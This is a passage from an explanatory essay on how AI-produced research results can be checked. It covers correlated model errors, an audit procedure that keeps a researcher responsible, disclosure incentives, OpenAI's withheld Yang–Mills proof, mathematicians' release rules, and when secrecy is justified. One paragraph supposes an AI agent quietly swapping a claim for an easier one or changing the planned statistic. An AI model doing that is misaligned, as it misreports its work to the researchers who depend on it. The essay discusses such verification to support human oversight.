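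A weaker checker can be useful if it makes different mistakes from the model it checks. In Hossain and colleagues' general test, the leading models were wrong 11 percent of the time on average and the small open models 34 percent, but the correlation between the two groups' errors was only 0.07. By the version of the formula for unequal error rates, a leading model and a small one would both be wrong about 4.8 percent of the time, compared with about 5.3 percent for two leading models from different providers. However, the unequal pair would disagree on about 35 percent of cases and the two leading models on only 11 percent, so a person would have to settle three times as many disagreements.

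### Keeping a person responsible

Tools that don't rely on a language model's judgement offer another way to avoid shared errors. In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (November 2026), Eigner and colleagues propose putting each result through such tools with different *grounds of trust*, meaning different reasons to believe what the tool reports. Lean relies on formal proof, for example, while an engineering simulator relies on approximations with known error limits.

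Before any tool runs, the researcher states the claims and what would count as confirming them. After that, nobody may change the wording without her approval. An AI system then writes a separate version of each claim for each tool. It works from the original wording each time, because translating one tool's code for another would copy any misreading. It then translates each version back into a plain sentence, such as "the code checks the identity for a = 2, b = 3 only".

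An audit then compares these versions with the original claim. One of its tests changes an assumption and runs the check again, as people can do with a Lean proof. The researcher reviews how the AI system interpreted ambiguous wording, decides what to do about each mismatch, and accepts or rejects the final verdicts.

Eigner and colleagues tried the tools on two short claims. One was that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ, for x from 0 upwards, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. The AI system tested both readings. Lean and the Wolfram Language, a system for symbolic mathematics, rejected the exact reading and proved the rounded one, while the engineering software MATLAB could settle neither. The three tools took 91 seconds to check both claims. Only the claim's author could say which reading was intended.

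The proposal also calls for a record of who did what. The record would quote the researcher's own words and list each point where she or the AI system changed the direction of the work. It would not give an overall percentage for the AI's share, because there is no common scale for one good idea and thousands of lines of code.

This procedure would make it much harder to quietly replace a claim with an easier one. Because the audit compares the code with the plan, it should catch an agent that takes the mean of the battery results instead of the median. It would not catch a faulty instrument, and the plan may not be sensible even if two statistics programs agree on a number.

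The weak point is that the same AI system, a version of Claude, writes the claims for every tool, the translations back and the audit. Eigner and colleagues acknowledge that if it misreads a claim the same way each time, the wrong statement will pass every tool. They suggest repeating the audit on a sample with a different model or a human reviewer. The human reviewer is probably the better choice, because the leading models make such similar errors. Different tools may also fail together, and the proposal cites a 1986 experiment in which separately written programs tended to fail on the same inputs.

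Nobody yet knows how well the whole procedure works. In the trial, Eigner and colleagues did not run the audit or keep the record of contributions, and they have not measured how many errors the method finds or how much of a researcher's time it takes. They could test this by applying the procedure to a few hundred claims, some of them deliberately mistranslated, and having a group of specialists check the same claims without it.

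The record might help in patent disputes over who conceived an invention, even if the checks turn out to be mediocre. But an AI system writes the record from the session logs, so a court would probably want to see the logs themselves.

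## Who may check: release rules, review committees and access

Nobody else can check a result, with or without AI, until its producer shares some evidence. A company can publish its evidence, show it to reviewers it chooses, or announce the result and withhold the evidence. OpenAI did all three within five weeks. On 21 September 2026 it announced that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing mathematical problems, but gave no details. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts. On 26 October it gave its Yang–Mills proof to five physicists and told everyone else only that the proof existed.

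### Why silence should be bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that withholding evidence shouldn't benefit the person who has it. They considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it at no cost. Buyers should then assume the worst about the product if the seller stays silent, so almost every seller discloses its quality.

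Suppose each company's result is worth a whole number of points from 1 to 10, all equally likely. If every company withheld its evidence, readers would value each claim at the average, 5.5, so a company with a result worth 6 or more would do better to publish its evidence. Only results worth 1 to 5 would then remain unsupported. Readers would lower their estimate of those claims to 3, and companies with a 4 or a 5 would publish too. The estimate would fall to 2, then to 1.5, until only a company with a 1 had no reason to publish. Economists call this *unravelling*.

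The argument assumes that disclosure has no downside for the company. If that were true of AI research, nobody would need release rules. A company can post a proof online for almost nothing, but competitors will learn from it, and even more from the logs. Suppose this loss is worth 2 points. Companies with an 8, 9 or 10 still publish, then those with a 7, then those with a 6. The process stops there because readers now value an unpublished result at 3, and a company with a 5 would also be left with 3 if it published. Half of the results stay hidden, and readers can't tell how good each one is.

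The argument also depends on readers being able to verify what they get. Nobody can judge a 1,147-page proof on the day it appears, so a weak result may pass for a strong one for months. Readers must also know that there is something to disclose. If OpenAI had not revealed in October that its model had attempted about 4,000 problems, nobody could have held its silence about the failures against it.

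Finally, the audience has to be suspicious of unsupported claims. Specialists may discount such a claim, but newspapers report it the same day, and customers and investors see it there. The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI and mathematics quoted by UC San Diego Today, warned that companies have strong incentives to "prematurely claim breakthroughs through press releases and blog posts".

Peter Woit reacted to the Yang–Mills announcement much as Grossman and Milgrom would predict. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, he noted that OpenAI had not explained what it meant by the theory's "existence" and guessed that the company had proved only an easier case, in a small volume of space. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI was claiming the existence part of the prize problem, which requires infinite space. Sceptical readers can trust a company less when it withholds details, but they can't tell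 from its silence what is missing.

### The Yang–Mills proof

The prize problem has two parts. The first is to show that Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that its equations define a consistent theory without approximations. The second, the mass gap, is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles. Mint reported that OpenAI's proof does not help with the second part.

OpenAI says its models wrote the Yang–Mills proof on 9 September and another for quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of quarks, on 18 September. The company postponed the release until it had a Lean version of the Yang–Mills proof, which it finished on 16 October. It could therefore have published the written proof and the Lean code when it announced the result ten days later. It did publish its papers on the Kakeya conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis that day.

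Instead, it left the decision to a "shepherding committee" of Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Gross, the chairman, shared a Nobel Prize for work on the force that binds quarks. Jaffe and Edward Witten wrote the official description of the prize problem. The committee wanted to be "convinced that it is correct" before releasing the proof, according to Hindustan Times.

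At a discussion at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, many mathematicians objected that AI companies had flooded the field with almost unreadable papers while keeping the details of other results secret. They argued that secrecy makes needless errors more likely and can create an illusion of progress. They also thought the companies were breaking their promises to be more open. Kevin Buzzard said the companies were doing only one part of the job.

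On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and statements in the Lean code were the standard ones, and whether the code matched the written proof. On 10 November they said they were satisfied and published the code, about a million lines, but withheld the written proof without giving a reason. Within hours, according to Woit's *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, other groups were using AI agents to derive similar documents from the code, so by then the committee was protecting very little by withholding the proof.

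On 25 November the committee released everything else it had, marked as unassessed, with a list of known problems. The release included the material on QCD and on what OpenAI had called a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles and forces. Woit objected in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that this construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass.

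### What the committee found

The committee had good reason to check the result before vouching for it. According to Douglas and colleagues, the formal theorem that OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. A construction can satisfy the general rules for a quantum theory without being Yang–Mills theory. A commenter on Woit's blog gave the example of a very complicated construction of a theory whose particles never interact. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on.

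This work was useful, but it didn't require secrecy. The five physicists could have run the same tests while everyone else read the proof. Bastounis and colleagues didn't need permission to compare OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its code, and they published the mismatches four weeks after the company released both.

Douglas and colleagues now favour holding such material for a short, fixed period, so that it is released with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. They compare this to arXiv, the preprint server, whose moderators hold submissions for a few days. One of Woit's readers answered with a better comparison, to moderators who post the titles and abstracts of extraordinary papers but withhold the papers themselves.

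The committee also had awkward incentives. OpenAI convened it and promised its members credit for their explanations, and that credit was worth more while nobody else could read the proof. No evidence shows that this influenced the five members, and they conceded that the group that applies such a policy should not set it. They want a professional society to hold an open discussion among physicists, and they have promised that until it takes place they will not delay any release.

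OpenAI handled its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis better. According to Engadget, the experts OpenAI asked to examine the published output included the scientists who had proposed the hypothesis. Those scientists know the subject well and have good reason to look for a mistake.

### The medallists' letter

Complaints about how AI companies release results began well before October. On 11 September, three days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, issued a joint letter. One of them, Tao (2026), published the full text in a blog post, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

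The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. In their words, solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, whereas AI companies use it as a benchmark. They fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. They also complain that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to isolate the new methods or cite earlier work, which raises questions of plagiarism.

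Proving every theorem in Lean wouldn't answer this objection, because the medallists care most about whether anyone understands the result. But they also point out that ideas from AI need willing mathematicians to develop them. Companies need the same mathematicians to check results, so mathematicians have some power to refuse. The medallists did not use that power, and they accept that AI could improve mathematical study. They call for urgent attention to the problem but propose no specific rules.

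More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two critical replies. In one, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that ideas of what counts as understanding, and even as a proof, have always changed. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that hardly anyone can master. The comparison is limited, because each part of that proof had a human author who could answer questions about it.

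M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, replied that nobody should be surprised if large companies have different goals from mathematicians. He agrees that understanding matters most, but notes that universities and journals have long rewarded people for producing papers, and finds it strange to blame machines for becoming good at it. This is the more damaging reply, because 25 Fields medallists could do much to change how departments hire.

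### The advisory group and its rules

OpenAI asked several mathematicians to join an external advisory board. They set up an independent group instead, according to *Ведущие математики создали независимую группу для работы с ИИ-компаниями* (2026), a Russian news report. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) announced itself on 21 September, with a website at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

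The nine members of OpenAI's group of mathematicians include Witten, Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer, as El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica* reported. OpenAI does not pay them. They may publish unsolicited advice, but they do not advise the company on the pace of its research. They did not all agree about the medallists' letter; Hairer signed it, and Gowers publicly explained why he did not.

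Hairer said it would be very naive to think that AI companies won't try to fit whatever the group says into their own publicity. Something similar happened without any effort by OpenAI when Engadget described the October results as "confirmed" by the group. But the group had said at its founding that it was not vouching for the results' number, content or correctness.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) followed on 29 September, after more than 600 mathematicians had answered a survey. The group first asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. If companies continue, the group says a mathematician who fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks. If nobody understands the paper yet, the company has further duties, which OpenAI only partly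 met on 6 October.

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Don't test advanced problems on models that others can't use | All the results came from such a model |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | Released 15 days after OpenAI announced that it had solved more than 100 problems |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, while it looked at alternatives |
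| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Provided for ten proofs |
| Publish the time and estimated cost for each result | An average only, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Done for about 42 percent |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 attempted |
| Cite related work and write readable papers | A promise to improve both in future releases |

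OpenAI said it had followed the group's guidelines, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, but this overstates its compliance. Leech and colleagues counted ten proofs with prompts, and they dispute that the accompanying summaries are "reasoning traces". OpenAI did best at providing material that helps readers check the theorems and worst at providing material that would help them check how the model found the proofs.

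AGMAI also wants the companies to pay for efforts to understand their results. It proposes that existing non-profit institutions distribute the money, so that neither the companies nor AGMAI would decide whose work gets support. The group also warns of a two-tier system in which AI companies get ahead of everyone else (The Indian Express, *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*). According to Capucci (2026), it thinks companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equal access to their best models. There is good reason to expect companies to resist this, because it would end their period of exclusive access.

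The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, rejected the October release. AHM (2026) called it "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The association reportedly has 752 members, too few to prevent checking across mathematics, but in a specialty with a dozen experts, a few refusals could leave a proof with no one competent to check it.

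### Checking how a result was made

If Lean accepts a proof and the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, a reader can trust the result without knowing how the model found the proof or how long it took. But OpenAI also told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and the proofs are not evidence for that claim about the model.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that people should treat such claims "as unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. He is right, because the claim that every published proof came from one agent and one prompt could be true and still misleading. OpenAI published results on about 9 percent of the problems it gave the model. If the model had one try at each problem, that is its success rate. If it had ten, a success rate of about 1 percent per try would give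 about the same total, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096.

A mathematician deciding whether to pay for the model would care a great deal whether its success rate is 9 percent or 1 percent. To find out, she would need the number of attempts, or access to the model. With access, outsiders could give the model 100 new problems of similar difficulty, with one try at each. The chance of three or more successes would be over 99 percent if the true rate were 9 percent, but only about 8 percent if it were 1 percent. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that a result costs $100 to $1,000, so the whole test might cost $10,000 to $100,000.

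OpenAI's average of three hours per result doesn't include the computing used on failures. If the model spent as long on each failure as on each success, it used about 32 hours for every problem it solved. The average also leaves out exceptions. OpenAI acknowledges that the proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, perhaps the most important in the release, did not come from its standard procedure.

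Replicators would need the version of the model that produced the results. OpenAI may train later versions on the published proofs, and a model that has seen a proof can repeat it without being able to find it. Replicators who reuse the old problems would also have to cut the model off from the internet so that it can't look up the proofs. Unless OpenAI keeps a frozen copy of the original version, a fair test becomes harder the longer it waits to give outsiders access.

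### Five ways to let others check

The remedies differ in what they reveal, who pays and who might come under the producer's influence.

| Remedy | What it reveals | Who pays | Who could be captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | The result to everyone, and the process if the logs are included | Readers, mostly with unpaid time | Hardly anyone, since any reader can object |
| Access for independent replicators | How well the model performs, without revealing its weights | The company or a funder | Replicators who hope for more access |
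| Confidential review | Everything the company chooses to show, but only to the reviewers | The company, or the reviewers with their time | Reviewers chosen or rewarded by the company |
| Deposit with a third party | Nothing at first, then whatever the agreed conditions allow | The depositor or a funder | A custodian that depends on the depositor's fees |
| Prize rules | The result to everyone, but not the process | The prize's sponsor, and readers | The prize committee, though a long wait makes this difficult |

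Full release works best for mathematics. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in three papers in 2002 and 2003, and several teams, without being appointed, spent about three years working through it and writing out the details. But OpenAI released 722 papers at once, so many that most may get no careful reader unless somebody pays for one. AGMAI's funding proposal therefore matters as much as its rules on publication.

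The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium prizes, considers a solution only after it has been published, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. The wait gives critics a fair chance to examine the solution, and rushing an announcement doesn't help anyone win the money. But the rule doesn't constrain a company that doesn't want the money. OpenAI, for example, said it would not claim the Navier–Stokes prize, and it got its publicity on the first day.

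Depositing a result could remove one excuse for announcing it early, the fear that somebody else will announce it first. On 9 September OpenAI could have published a *hash* of its Yang–Mills proof. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single letter of the file changes the code, so the company could later have shown which proof it had on that date without revealing any of it. It could then have waited to announce the result until the committee had finished. A hash doesn't show that the proof is right. A custodian who also held the logs and a frozen copy of the model could help with disputes over how the company found the proof, but AI companies would worry about theft of the weights.

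Of the remedies in the table, only giving replicators access to the model lets them directly test claims about what it can do. The company should not choose the replicators or the problems. A funder could make this access a condition of its support. In the Genesis templates, teams with closed data are asked only to describe how others could validate their results.

### When secrecy is justified

A proof about quantum fields is unlikely to hurt anyone, so the committee had no danger to weigh against openness. But publishing a recipe for a more contagious virus could let one malicious reader do enormous harm, and nobody could withdraw the recipe afterwards.

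In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug company reported that they had told their AI system to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. They published an account of the experiment but not the list, so readers learned that the danger was real but could not check most of the molecules. Withholding the list was reasonable, because confirming that a new poison works helps almost nobody except people who want to use it.

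The producer of a result shouldn't be the only judge of whether it is too dangerous to publish, because the producer could also use that claim to hide a weak result or protect a lead. In December 2011 a US government advisory board recommended that two research teams leave key details out of papers on making bird flu spread between ferrets. After seeing revised versions in March 2012, the board changed its mind, and the journals published both papers within about three months. Whether or not the final decision was right, people outside the laboratories had read the full evidence, and others could challenge their judgment.

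Confidential review suits dangerous biology much better than mathematics, provided that a government or scientific body picks the reviewers. The reviewers could publish whether the result holds and how they tested it, but withhold the instructions for reproducing it.

A fixed deadline, such as the one the Yang–Mills committee now favours, would not work here. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, and the information does little damage once users have installed the repair. A virus would be just as dangerous after 90 days, so the reviewers would have to delay release until the danger has fallen, for example because people have been vaccinated, and accept that for some results this may never happen.
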